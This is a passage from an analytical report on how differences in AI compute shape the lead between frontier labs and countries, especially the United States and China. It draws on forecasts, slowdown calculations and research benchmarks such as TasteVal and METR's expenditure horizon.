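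The scenario was also more favourable than a follower's real position, because the interviewers told the researchers that the company had enough compute to run all the copies in addition to its normal supply. A follower would have to take chips for its automated researchers from its experiments or its customers. One interviewee expected companies to hire out some of their AI workers to earn money for more chips, which would help whichever company had more of these workers.

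The sample was only five people, found through the interviewers' own contacts, and Forethought thinks their views are most typical of researchers who expect fast progress. Some of them may still have been too cautious. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The calculation uses METR's November 2026 assessment that the company's progress had sped up about twofold in total, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of that acceleration. If 1.7 is right, partial automation has already produced a larger speed-up than the 1.5-fold one that Researcher 1 expected from full automation in the short run.

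*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. This is evidence against the strongest claims that compute limits the acceleration. It is weaker evidence about a lab that is behind, because Anthropic's spending on compute was rising steeply over the same period, and a lab with a fast-growing supply of chips is the least likely to show a shortage.

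In earlier interviews, researchers were too cautious about automation itself. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. All eight said that over the next five years AI would mostly automate writing and debugging code, rather than forming hypotheses or analysing results. One called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Less than two years later, Claude agents designed every experiment in the supervision project described earlier. The interviewees did mention compute as a possible obstacle, because agents are expensive to run, especially if they run their own experiments.

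### Taking away four-fifths of the chips

The leader has more labour and the usual compute, while a follower has the usual labour and less compute. A commenter in an online debate about algorithmic progress has estimated how much less compute would slow software improvement. With the same human researchers and a fifth of the compute, the commenter expects software to improve about 2 times more slowly. If AI systems do all the research, the commenter expects the same cut to make it about 3.5 times slower.

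The commenter assumes that the speed of human research rises with roughly the square root of compute, so a fivefold cut in compute would slow it by a factor of 2.2. Survey answers collected for *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, imply an exponent of 0.43 rather than 0.5, which would reduce the slowdown to a factor of 2.0.

Automation adds a second loss, since a lab with a fifth of the chips can run only a fifth as many automated researchers. Those it still runs are as fast and capable as before. Losing parallel workers hurts less than slowing everyone down, so the commenter halves the exponent on labour from 0.5 to 0.25. Adding the exponent of 0.5 for experiments gives 0.75, so a fivefold cut in chips slows research by a factor of 3.3. The commenter rounds this up to 3.5 because experiments may matter more once labour is abundant, and because a lab short of chips may also have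 to run slower or less capable researchers.

Slowdowns by factors of 2 and 3.5 correspond to exponents on compute of 0.43 and 0.78. The table applies these exponents to other compute gaps, including the 3.5-fold gap Parrack estimates between leading American and Chinese labs.

| Compute gap | Follower's slowdown with human researchers | Follower's slowdown with automated research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
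| 3.5 | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 5 | 2 times | 3.5 times |
| 7 | 2.3 times | 4.5 times |

Parrack also argues that a compute advantage increasingly becomes an advantage in speed and manpower as AI improves. For a gap of 3.5, Parrack gave a slowdown of 1.9, which lies between the two columns, as one might expect while research is partly automated.

The last figure in the table is also close to the 4.7 obtained by applying Forethought's speed-up calculation to two labs. This agreement gives only limited support to either figure. Both calculations give compute and labour equal weight and penalise only parallel work, so they would agree even if that structure were wrong. The exponents are also judgements or survey answers.

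### Pooling a country's chips

Forecasters have used judgements like these to predict the gap between the United States and China. In *AI 2027*, published in 2025, China steals American algorithms and finished models but stays three to six months behind through 2028. Many readers thought this underestimated China, and the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* answers them with an argument about compute.

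The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and it expected these shares to last through 2027. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and nothing leaks, the formula for the follower's lag converts this fivefold gap into 16 months, which is much longer than six months.

But American chips belong to many companies. By the group's estimate, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China begins in 2026 to gather chips into one national project, which ends up with 10% of the world's compute, while the country as a whole has 15%. The United States does not pool its chips, and its leading company has 15 to 20%. That company then has only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of the Chinese project, and the lag formula gives a lag of four to seven months. Theft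 and ordinary leakage shorten that to roughly the scenario's three to six months.

The group calls its assumptions conservative. It assumes that the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, and that China concentrates nearly all its compute within about a year while the United States concentrates hardly any of its own. Relaxing any of these assumptions widens the American lead. China's pooled compute would also be less useful than its size suggests if it mixed Huawei and Nvidia chips in data centres built for different companies.

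Later measurements support the forecast's American figures better than its Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025, so a leader with 15 to 20% about a year later is plausible. But Parrack now estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China. If the United States still has 75% of the world's compute, China has about 8%, and a project that pooled two-thirds of China's share would have less than 6%. The American leader would have 2.7 to 3.6 times as much compute as that project, which would lag by 10 to 13 months without leakage.

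It is also unclear whether Beijing wants such a project. In written testimony to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Kyle Chan says that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, government services and many other areas, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence. National programmes encourage the use of AI across all these areas. A government with that aim has a strong reason to leave chips with the companies that already hold them. China's labs looked like separate businesses in January 2026, when MiniMax and Z.ai each went public.

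Chan also says the best Chinese models trail American ones by several months or more. That is close to the lead in the scenario, but it doesn't show that the argument about pooling is right. If Chinese labs have stayed this close without merging, leakage, or something else the compute shares leave out, must be a larger part of the reason.

### Whether Chinese talent could make up the difference

Critics of the forecast point to China's researchers. The country has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The AI Futures Project replies that America recruits from the whole world and algorithmic secrets leak too quickly for either side to build much of an advantage. It adds that even if China had two to four times the talent, this would not be enough.

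The group's reasoning is based on its model of automated research. In the model, if AI systems increase a company's research workforce 1,000-fold and each is as productive as the best human researchers alive, progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the company must still test its ideas with the same compute. The group argues that, by comparison, having two to four times the talent would make little difference.

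That conclusion doesn't quite follow for the period in which people do the research. A 25-fold speed-up from 1,000 times the labour implies an exponent of 0.47, so doubling the talent makes research 1.4 times as fast and quadrupling it, 1.9 times. On the commenter's exponent, a compute gap of 1.5 to 2 slows a lab with human researchers by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.35. China would come out slightly ahead. The 0.47 exponent is somewhat too high, since part of the 25-fold speed-up comes from the researchers' quality, but twice or four times the talent would still be worth having.

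The argument is stronger for the period after automation. If the leading American company has AI researchers equivalent to 1,000 times its human staff, a rival with four times as many people adds almost nothing by comparison.

The group adds that OpenAI spent six times as much on compute as on labour, and takes this as a sign of what the company considers important. The accounts in the previous section suggest a ratio closer to three for research alone. Either ratio shows that compute plays a large role but, like the budget data, doesn't show whether talent could replace it.

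### A short lead at high speed

*AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China agree to slow down. The group does not expect the winner of the current race to have much of a lead, but it warns that if the winner's AI systems remained under control, a tiny group of people could command the world's only superintelligent systems "for some months".

These two statements are compatible if progress is fast. At 25 times the old pace, a lead of 3 to 6 months is equivalent to 6 to 12 years of progress at the old pace. The follower might reach the same point in half a year, but by then the leader could have used its advantage to sabotage a rival's data centres or win concessions from other governments. Once research is automated, the length of a lead in months is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters.

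The scenario's remedy includes deliberately publishing all AI research, which allows dozens of companies around the world to catch up. This suggests that the group thinks limited access to research is part of what keeps those companies behind. However, they have an easier task than today's followers, because the frontier in the scenario advances slowly until 2040.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote again about the theft of AI technology. They now expect that in 2027 a company will have AI researchers good enough to replace even the best human team, unless developers deliberately slow down. If a company does reach that point, they think China could probably steal the training recipe and might also get the model's weights. If China stole only the recipe, the leader would keep part of its lead, because a training run that takes the leader three months would take six on half as many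 chips.

An early takeoff favours the United States and a late one favours China, because the group expects China's chip shortage to ease and China has an advantage in energy. *Why America Wins* said China might make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement was mediocre. Strict controls on chipmaking equipment could delay this until the late 2030s. The paper described a slight American lead in 2027 that shrinks almost to nothing by 2030 under weak enforcement, and a strong lead lasting to 2035 and beyond under strict enforcement.

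Lifland and Kokotajlo's timeline forecasts have moved a good deal. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and were somewhat more confident in their model. Less than three months later, the METR assessment put AI's acceleration of progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

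The group first predicted progress that was too fast and then, at least on this measure, too slow. These revisions don't directly test its view of the lead, because the model behind them forecasts only when the leading company will reach each milestone. But if a forecast of who leads depends on whether takeoff comes in 2027 or 2030, it can be no more certain than the forecast of that date.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

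Anthropic expects a longer lead if Washington acts. Its May 2026 essay describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects transformative AI to exist. In the first, the United States has largely stopped China from using smuggling, offshore data centres and distillation to keep up. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, these routes stay open or the US government loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

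In the second version, Chinese labs also use American models for their own AI research. Whitfill raised this possibility, that a follower could rent the leader's newest model. Such renting would weaken the link between a country's chips and its supply of automated researchers.

The essay attributes the long lead to the feedback loop between compute and algorithms described earlier, calling algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". It also cites Chinese executives who complain that a chip shortage is holding them back, and says that in China it is mainly officials and state media who call the controls futile.

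Software can multiply the value of chips and still substitute for them, since better software lets a follower train an equally good model on fewer chips. Anthropic's stronger argument is that a follower with fewer chips will struggle to find that software first.

The essay gives no calculation for its range of 12 to 24 months, but the earlier models show what such a lead would require. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and nothing leaks, a follower settles 12 months behind a leader with 3.3 times its compute, and 24 months behind a leader with 11 times its compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America roughly 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. Applying that national ratio to the leading labs, and assuming no leakage, gives a lead of about 24 months, the top of the essay's range. In Gan's model, a lead cannot exceed the average time that an advance stays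 private, so a 12-month lead requires less than 8.4% of the capability gap to leak each month, and a 24-month lead less than 4.2%. In Gan's main scenario, 10.6% of the gap leaks each month.

The forecast therefore depends at least as much on secrecy as on chips, which fits the essay's call for action against distillation. Chip controls might also help with secrecy, because distillation takes compute, but they would not stop researchers from changing jobs.

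Anthropic would gain commercially from the policies it recommends. It wants the government to restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips, make clear that copying its models' outputs is illegal, and promote American AI abroad. That doesn't make its reasoning wrong, and the company knows more than outsiders about its own use of compute. But the scenarios are meant to persuade policymakers, and the one in which the government follows the company's advice turns out well in every area.

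The forecasts of Anthropic and the AI Futures Project are closer than they seem. The AI Futures Project forecast a lead of three to six months if enforcement is weak and China pools its chips, but expected a strong and lasting lead under strict enforcement. Anthropic likewise expects a gap of only a few months if the loopholes stay open. Both treat compute as decisive and think policy will determine how large the compute gap becomes.

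### Reasons to expect that scarce compute matters less

Forecasters who downplay compute limits are usually arguing about how fast AI will improve. The blog post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* responds to the objection that a shortage of compute will make AI's rise take decades. It argues that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and that such efficiency gains already account for about half of the growth in AI's effective scale since 2020. So if compute stopped growing but algorithms improved ten times as fast, overall progress would still be five times as fast.

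Finding ways to make progress with a fixed stock of chips may not help a follower catch up, because the leader can run the same kind of automated researchers in larger numbers. The follower gains on the leader only if it finds an efficiency that the leader lacks, or if the leader runs out of useful ways to use its extra chips.

A more direct argument, from the online debate that produced the 2- and 3.5-fold estimates, is that three of the largest algorithmic advances, including the transformer design behind modern language models, first appeared in experiments that one H100 could run in about an hour. A country with a seventh of the leader's chips can run any number of those experiments. But large advances are probably the easiest to notice in a small test, and the many minor improvements that labs now keep secret may be harder to detect without big runs.

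A lack of data might also limit research. One of Forethought's interviewees pointed out that robotics, protein folding and the control of fusion reactors depend on data from the physical world, which would arrive very slowly compared with the speed of AI thought. If data becomes the main limit, a cut in compute would slow research less, and a country with many factories could have an advantage that chip counts don't measure. The commenter who made the two slowdown estimates doubted that this would change them much, because a lab with more inference compute can serve more users and send out more AI systems to collect data.

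## Experiments on whether better research saves compute

AI researchers' guesses about how much better thinking could increase what a fixed supply of chips can achieve range from a few per cent to tenfold or more. Experiments can narrow this range, at least for small problems. An experimenter gives several researchers the same problem and the same chip, then compares how much compute each needs to reach the same result.

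### Eight problems on one chip

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran this comparison with 24 human experts and 20 AI models in *TasteVal*, a benchmark from October. They studied "research taste", the ability to pick problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it tests only experiment design and interpretation. Its eight tasks include choosing training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret, but in a published example from outside the set, the participant selects 500 million tokens (fragments of words) from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A small model trained on a better selection predicts clean text more accurately.

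The researchers, human or AI, describe each experiment in words instead of writing code. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, programs the experiment, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results without advice. The researcher then decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours in total, and thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours. This setup prevents a good programmer with poor ideas from winning. It doesn't seem to distort the results much, since Opus 4.8 did about as well when it did both jobs itself.

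The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field first, and none could use AI to design experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and their best attempt became the expert baseline. Each model made six attempts per task.

The main result is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. For a weaker model, the multiplier depends on how quickly the expert matches the model's final result, and a multiplier of 0.07 means that this took about three hours. The table gives some results.

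| Researcher | Developer | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best human expert | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 0.59 (0.33–1.49) | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
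| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 0.45 (0.31–0.71) | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 0.09 (0.04–0.19) | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

A multiplier of 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 needed about 17 hours of chip time to do what the best expert did with 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary by orders of magnitude from task to task. The ranking is more reliable than you would expect from the intervals, since a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others.

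### Why compute savings grew faster than scores

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Before that, it doubled every 14 months. Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

Diminishing returns can explain the difference. Gains shrink as a run goes on, so a slightly better final score takes many more hours of chip time. Suppose that, late in a run, each doubling of compute adds 12% of the expert's final score. The expert would then need 2.2 times the compute to match a researcher who finishes 14% higher.

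This may also explain much of the acceleration. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, final scores rose 2.4-fold and the compute multiplier rose 4-fold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, scores rose only 1.6-fold but the multiplier rose 8-fold. The newer models work on the flat part of the curve, where a small gain in quality saves a lot of compute. So the 3-month doubling time doesn't show that AI researchers are improving ever faster. The doubling time could also easily change on other problems or with a longer budget.

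The compute multiplier is still the more useful number for a lab that is short of chips, because it is measured in compute. It also changes little when the budget shrinks. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated it as if every run had stopped early, and Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for any cut-off of 10 hours or more.

### The Chinese models

The leader's models also have larger multipliers. GLM-5.3, the best Chinese model in the test, needs 3.9 times as much compute as Opus 5.5, and Kimi K3 needs 5.1 times as much. At one doubling every 3 months, those ratios amount to about six and seven months of progress. Because the doubling time is uncertain, GLM-5.3 could be three to ten months behind.

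The Chinese models are improving quickly, and Kimi K3 has five times the multiplier of Kimi K2.5. GLM-5.3 is level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both Kimi models often returned malformed responses, which may have hurt their results slightly, though provider errors caused long delays in very few runs.

Suppose these multipliers applied to all of a lab's experiments, and a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, as Parrack estimates. If the American lab lets Opus 5.5 design its experiments and the Chinese lab uses GLM-5.3, the American lab has about 14 times as much effective experimental compute. If the Chinese lab leaves its best people in charge instead, the ratio falls to 8, which is still more than twice the ratio in chips. If it can get access to the American model and uses that, the ratio returns to 3.5. Better research doesn't make up for the Chinese lab's missing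 chips in any of these cases, because its experiments are never better designed than the American lab's.

### What one chip can and cannot show

These calculations go beyond the evidence, because TasteVal measures compute used in sequence. A multiplier of 2 means that a researcher finishes in half the time on the same chip, not that the researcher needs half as many chips. A lab with a seventh of the leader's chips can still give a researcher one H100 for 40 hours, but it can support fewer researchers at once. It needs to know how well a researcher works with fewer experiments running in parallel. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel compute is probably growing faster than the one they measured, which would favour whoever has the best models.

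The tasks are also much tidier than work on a large cluster. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, and nobody has to coordinate with others. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts in the comparison could see their scores. But frontier research often requires people to invent their own measure of progress, so the models' advantage over people may well be smaller there.

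Compute is an unusually small share of the cost in this test too. Forty hours of H100 time at $2.50 an hour cost $100, about 1% of the cost of an expert's run and 35% of the cost of an Opus 5.5 run. By contrast, compute makes up roughly three quarters of combined spending on compute and staff in the company accounts that are public.

The benchmark does show thinking replacing experiments, which is the substitution that σ describes. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. It began to predict results and to set conditions for stopping a bad run early. This raised its compute efficiency by a further 38%, though the interval includes no gain, and raised the total cost by 53%. The extra thinking isn't worth its cost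 when a chip costs $2.50 an hour, but it could be well worth it when an experiment uses a thousand chips, since the thinking needn't cost a thousand times more. A follower has to run both the thinking and the experiments on the same stock of chips, but it would gain from moving some chips from large experiments to thinking.

A researcher who could predict every result would need no experiments, but models are some way from that. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030.

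The models saved compute by choosing well among ideas that every lab can read about, not by inventing new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model check 540 of the models' submissions against the literature, and it found no new structural component in any of them. The human submissions had none either, and most of them combined published methods. A follower that wants an efficiency the leader doesn't have would need to invent something new, which neither the people nor the models did here.

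The basic model of two labs assumes that better software does nothing for experiments, but TasteVal suggests that better AI models help labs get more out of them. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that this effect could make a fully automated lab's progress self-sustaining under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider. If a third of research spending still goes to people, it could do so only under the more favourable assumptions. They call the calculation a naive extrapolation because it assumes that a trend from one chip holds at the frontier. If the trend does hold, having the better AI model, as the leader does at present, helps a lab more than the basic model assumes.

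### What people and agents achieve for the same money

In July 2026 METR proposed a different measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an AI agent make equal progress on a problem. Below that budget the agent makes more progress than people do, and above it people make more.

METR tested this using a public speedrun in which programmers compete to train the small NanoGPT model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. They have cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two minutes. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods suggested that cutting the time by a further 1% takes about 16 hours of work, which METR prices at $2,500.

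It then gave six models up to $10,000 each and access to 32 GPUs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived retesting. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a final speed-up of about 1%, while Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and a final speed-up of about 1.5%. The speedrun's maintainer described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted only some of them. The horizons depend heavily on what human progress costs. If each 1% speed-up costs people only $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

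The split of spending is better evidence about chips than the horizons are. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the agents' spending. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPU time for all their records, or about $280 per record, and the six records they discussed in detail gained 1.6% on average. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." At its horizon, Opus 4.8 had gained 1.3% and had probably spent at least $2,300 on experiments, about eight times what a person spends on one record.

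In this case, good judgement saved a great deal of compute. But METR thinks its own setup was wasteful, since an agent that always has 32 GPUs available has little reason to use them sparingly. The contributors also did a lot of thinking that the GPU costs don't include, which one of them put at 500 hours over a year.

Agents look better on TasteVal. On the four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against cost, Opus 5.5 beat people at every budget they observed, so it has no expenditure horizon there. Opus 5.5 is newer than any model METR tested, but the tasks also differ. The TasteVal tasks were new and had many easy gains left, whereas dozens of people had worked on NanoGPT for almost two years. A frontier lab's training methods are surely more like NanoGPT in this respect.

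### Changing the budget but not the researcher

TasteVal and the expenditure horizon compare different researchers. To learn how much a shortage of compute hurts research, an experimenter should keep the researcher the same and change the budget. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a small scale. It gave AI agents $500 to improve an open model with 35 billion parameters on a given benchmark by changing its training data, its training settings and the tools around it. It then repeated four of the runs with $1,000.

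Three of the four scores went up, two of them by less than 3 percentage points. In the fourth run, on a test of command-line work, Opus 5 spent almost twice as much as before and scored 6 points lower. With only one run for each combination, these differences could all be chance. None of the agents used up its $1,000, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of scarcity. A better version would cut the budget until the agents ran out.

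Spending did not explain the differences between agents. Meng and colleagues scored each agent by how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score it closed, averaged over five benchmarks. Opus 5 came first with 48%, at a cost of $1,910. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was third with 43% for $1,096, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 41% for $1,343. The Chinese disadvantage was much smaller than in TasteVal. However, the agents could practise on the test tasks, and much of the improvement came from better tools around the model rather than from training it. When the agents compared a heavily trained version of the model with a more lightly trained one, the heavily trained version did worse in eight cases out of ten.

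In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested six research-agent designs, all using the same underlying model, on 18 machine-learning problems. Runs that used more tokens or more time did not get significantly better results. But every run was limited to 100 experiments, so this is evidence about how agents search rather than about how many chips they need.

On open-ended questions, more compute may not help current agents much. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Among other failings, the agents didn't back out of dead ends and were poorly aware of their resources. If such failings are still what limits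 automated research, a leader can't yet turn all its extra chips into progress. That would help a follower, but perhaps only temporarily, since the next models may not have the same failings.

### Whether small experiments find what works at scale

A lab that can run only small experiments must also worry about whether their results will hold in a large training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model and swapped its components, one at a time, for older ones.

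Most of the components individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes together, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other things that couldn't be tested, the total stayed below a factor of 100.

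They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. The other changes since 2017 gave about the same benefit at every size. Extrapolating to the training compute of a typical notable model of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. This is the product of a factor of 352 from the transformer, 3.7 from Chinchilla scaling (the discovery that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data) and 2.6 from everything else.

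This is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformers in the experiment had 29 million parameters and the typical 2023 model used more than a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin. Few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study also covers only the period before reasoning models and the recent growth of reinforcement learning.

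Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from algorithmic progress. For a developer still working at the smallest scale, they put the decade's gain at perhaps 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips. This holds when progress is measured against the LSTM, but it matters less between two labs that both use transformers. A follower that trains the same kind of model on a seventh of the compute is behind by a factor of 7, regardless of how an LSTM would have performed. Gundlach and colleagues similarly note that a series of ever larger models with one fixed improvement can show 63% annual progress against the LSTM and none against an ordinary transformer.

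The more serious problem for a follower is discovering new methods. If a method helps only at large scale, a lab without much compute may discard it. Such a lab would have kept the transformer, because its advantage was already clear in runs that take one H100 less than a minute. It might have missed Chinchilla scaling, because the older rule for balancing model size and data was nearly as good at the sizes its inventors had tried and went wrong only at larger ones.

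Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known advances into two groups. They call an advance compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at large scale, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale. They class the transformer and mixture-of-experts, which activates only part of a model for each word, as compute-dependent. From published results, they estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and mixture-of-experts by a factor of 7 to 11. The compute-independent advances, such as a better way of encoding word order, each cut it by less than a factor of 2.

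Their own experiments used models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Change to the model | Group | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
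| Three compute-independent changes together | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A gain below 1 means that the change made training less efficient. Both compute-dependent methods reduced efficiency in the smaller model and reduced it only slightly in the larger one. This fits the theory, but neither method showed a benefit at either size. The "independent" gains halved when the model doubled in size, which does not fit that label. Sanderson and colleagues stopped training after a fixed number of steps, long before the models had finished learning, so some of these gains may just reflect faster early progress.

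One of the team presented an earlier version of the work in an essay for Epoch AI (Josephson, in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*), and it drew sharp criticism. The only compute-dependent method in those experiments was multi-query attention, which is meant to make finished models more efficient to run, but the experiments measured only training. The published version partly answers the objection by adding sparse attention. That method is mainly useful for very long texts, so the experiments were not much of a test of it either.

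The critic's main point still holds. A benefit that grows with scale can be predicted from small experiments if it grows along a smooth curve that researchers can extend. Neither study measured how often such predictions fail, which is what a follower needs to know. Another participant in the discussion concluded that if most breakthroughs help more at larger scale, then growing compute has sustained the past pace of algorithmic progress, and a lab's progress would slow if its compute stopped growing.

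*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how much compute past discoveries took. It catalogues 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have found half of them with no more than eight H100s. Among innovations that took significant compute, the compute required doubled every year, more slowly than the world's stock of AI chips has grown. A national follower has far more than eight H100s, so these figures suggest that it has enough compute for most individual discoveries. They don't show how many failed ideas a lab has to test along the way.

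### An experiment that would measure σ

Statistical estimates of σ from lab budgets differ partly because labs choose their own mix of chips and people. Random assignment would remove that problem. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. They also propose scaling experiments to check whether methods from small runs work in large ones, and a study of how much past progress came from better data.

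Varying compute alone shows how much a compute shortage slows research, but to find σ an experimenter has to vary labour as well. Four groups would be enough in principle. The first gets a standard amount of both inputs, the second seven times the compute, the third seven times the labour, and the fourth seven times both. The experimenter then multiplies the second group's speed-up by the third's and compares the product with the fourth's. In the production function that Whitfill and Wu use, the two are equal if σ is 1. The product is smaller if compute and labour are complements and larger if they are substitutes, whatever the weights on the two inputs. Cunningham and colleagues would ask research managers to guess the answer to almost the same question, whereas an experiment would measure it.

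The table shows the speed-ups to expect, with equal weights and λ = 0.6.

| σ | 7 times the compute, or 7 times the labour | 7 times both | 49 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 1 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 2.58 | 2.1 times | 3.2 times | 5.7 times |

At seven times the labour, the three values of σ are hard to tell apart, because the 95% intervals in TasteVal often span a factor of 4 and the difference to detect here is between 1.6 and 2.1. At 49 times the labour, the predictions are much further apart. Hiring people on that scale for an experiment would be impractical, but AI agents could supply the labour, either as more copies or through longer thinking. These two methods should be tested separately, since copies get in each other's way.

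TasteVal already has part of the data. Opus 5.0 attempted the tasks with several amounts of thinking, and its scores after 5, 10 and 20 hours show what it achieved with less compute. This grid of scores could be used to make a first estimate of σ for small problems. The estimate would be imperfect, because a researcher who knows that only 10 hours are available plans differently from one who expects 40.

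A purpose-built version needn't be expensive. It would cost roughly $220,000 for the four groups with eight tasks and six attempts each, at the cost of an Opus 5.5 run ($100 for the chip and $182 for the models). But the same design would need frontier-sized training runs to find σ for near-frontier experiments, where the budget data suggest it could be close to zero. Ho and Whitfill point out that very few organisations can pay for those runs.

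## How much compute the leaders and followers have

Nobody publishes a full list of who has which AI chips. Estimates of the compute gap range from the United States having about 3 times as much as China to more than 20 times as much, mostly because analysts count different chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, compares only the chips that each country owns and puts China's at less than 5% of America's in 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, and its highest estimate for China implies that the United States has about 3 times as much compute. The gap between a leading American lab and a leading Chinese one is even less certain, and it matters more for who has the best AI.

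### How analysts count chips

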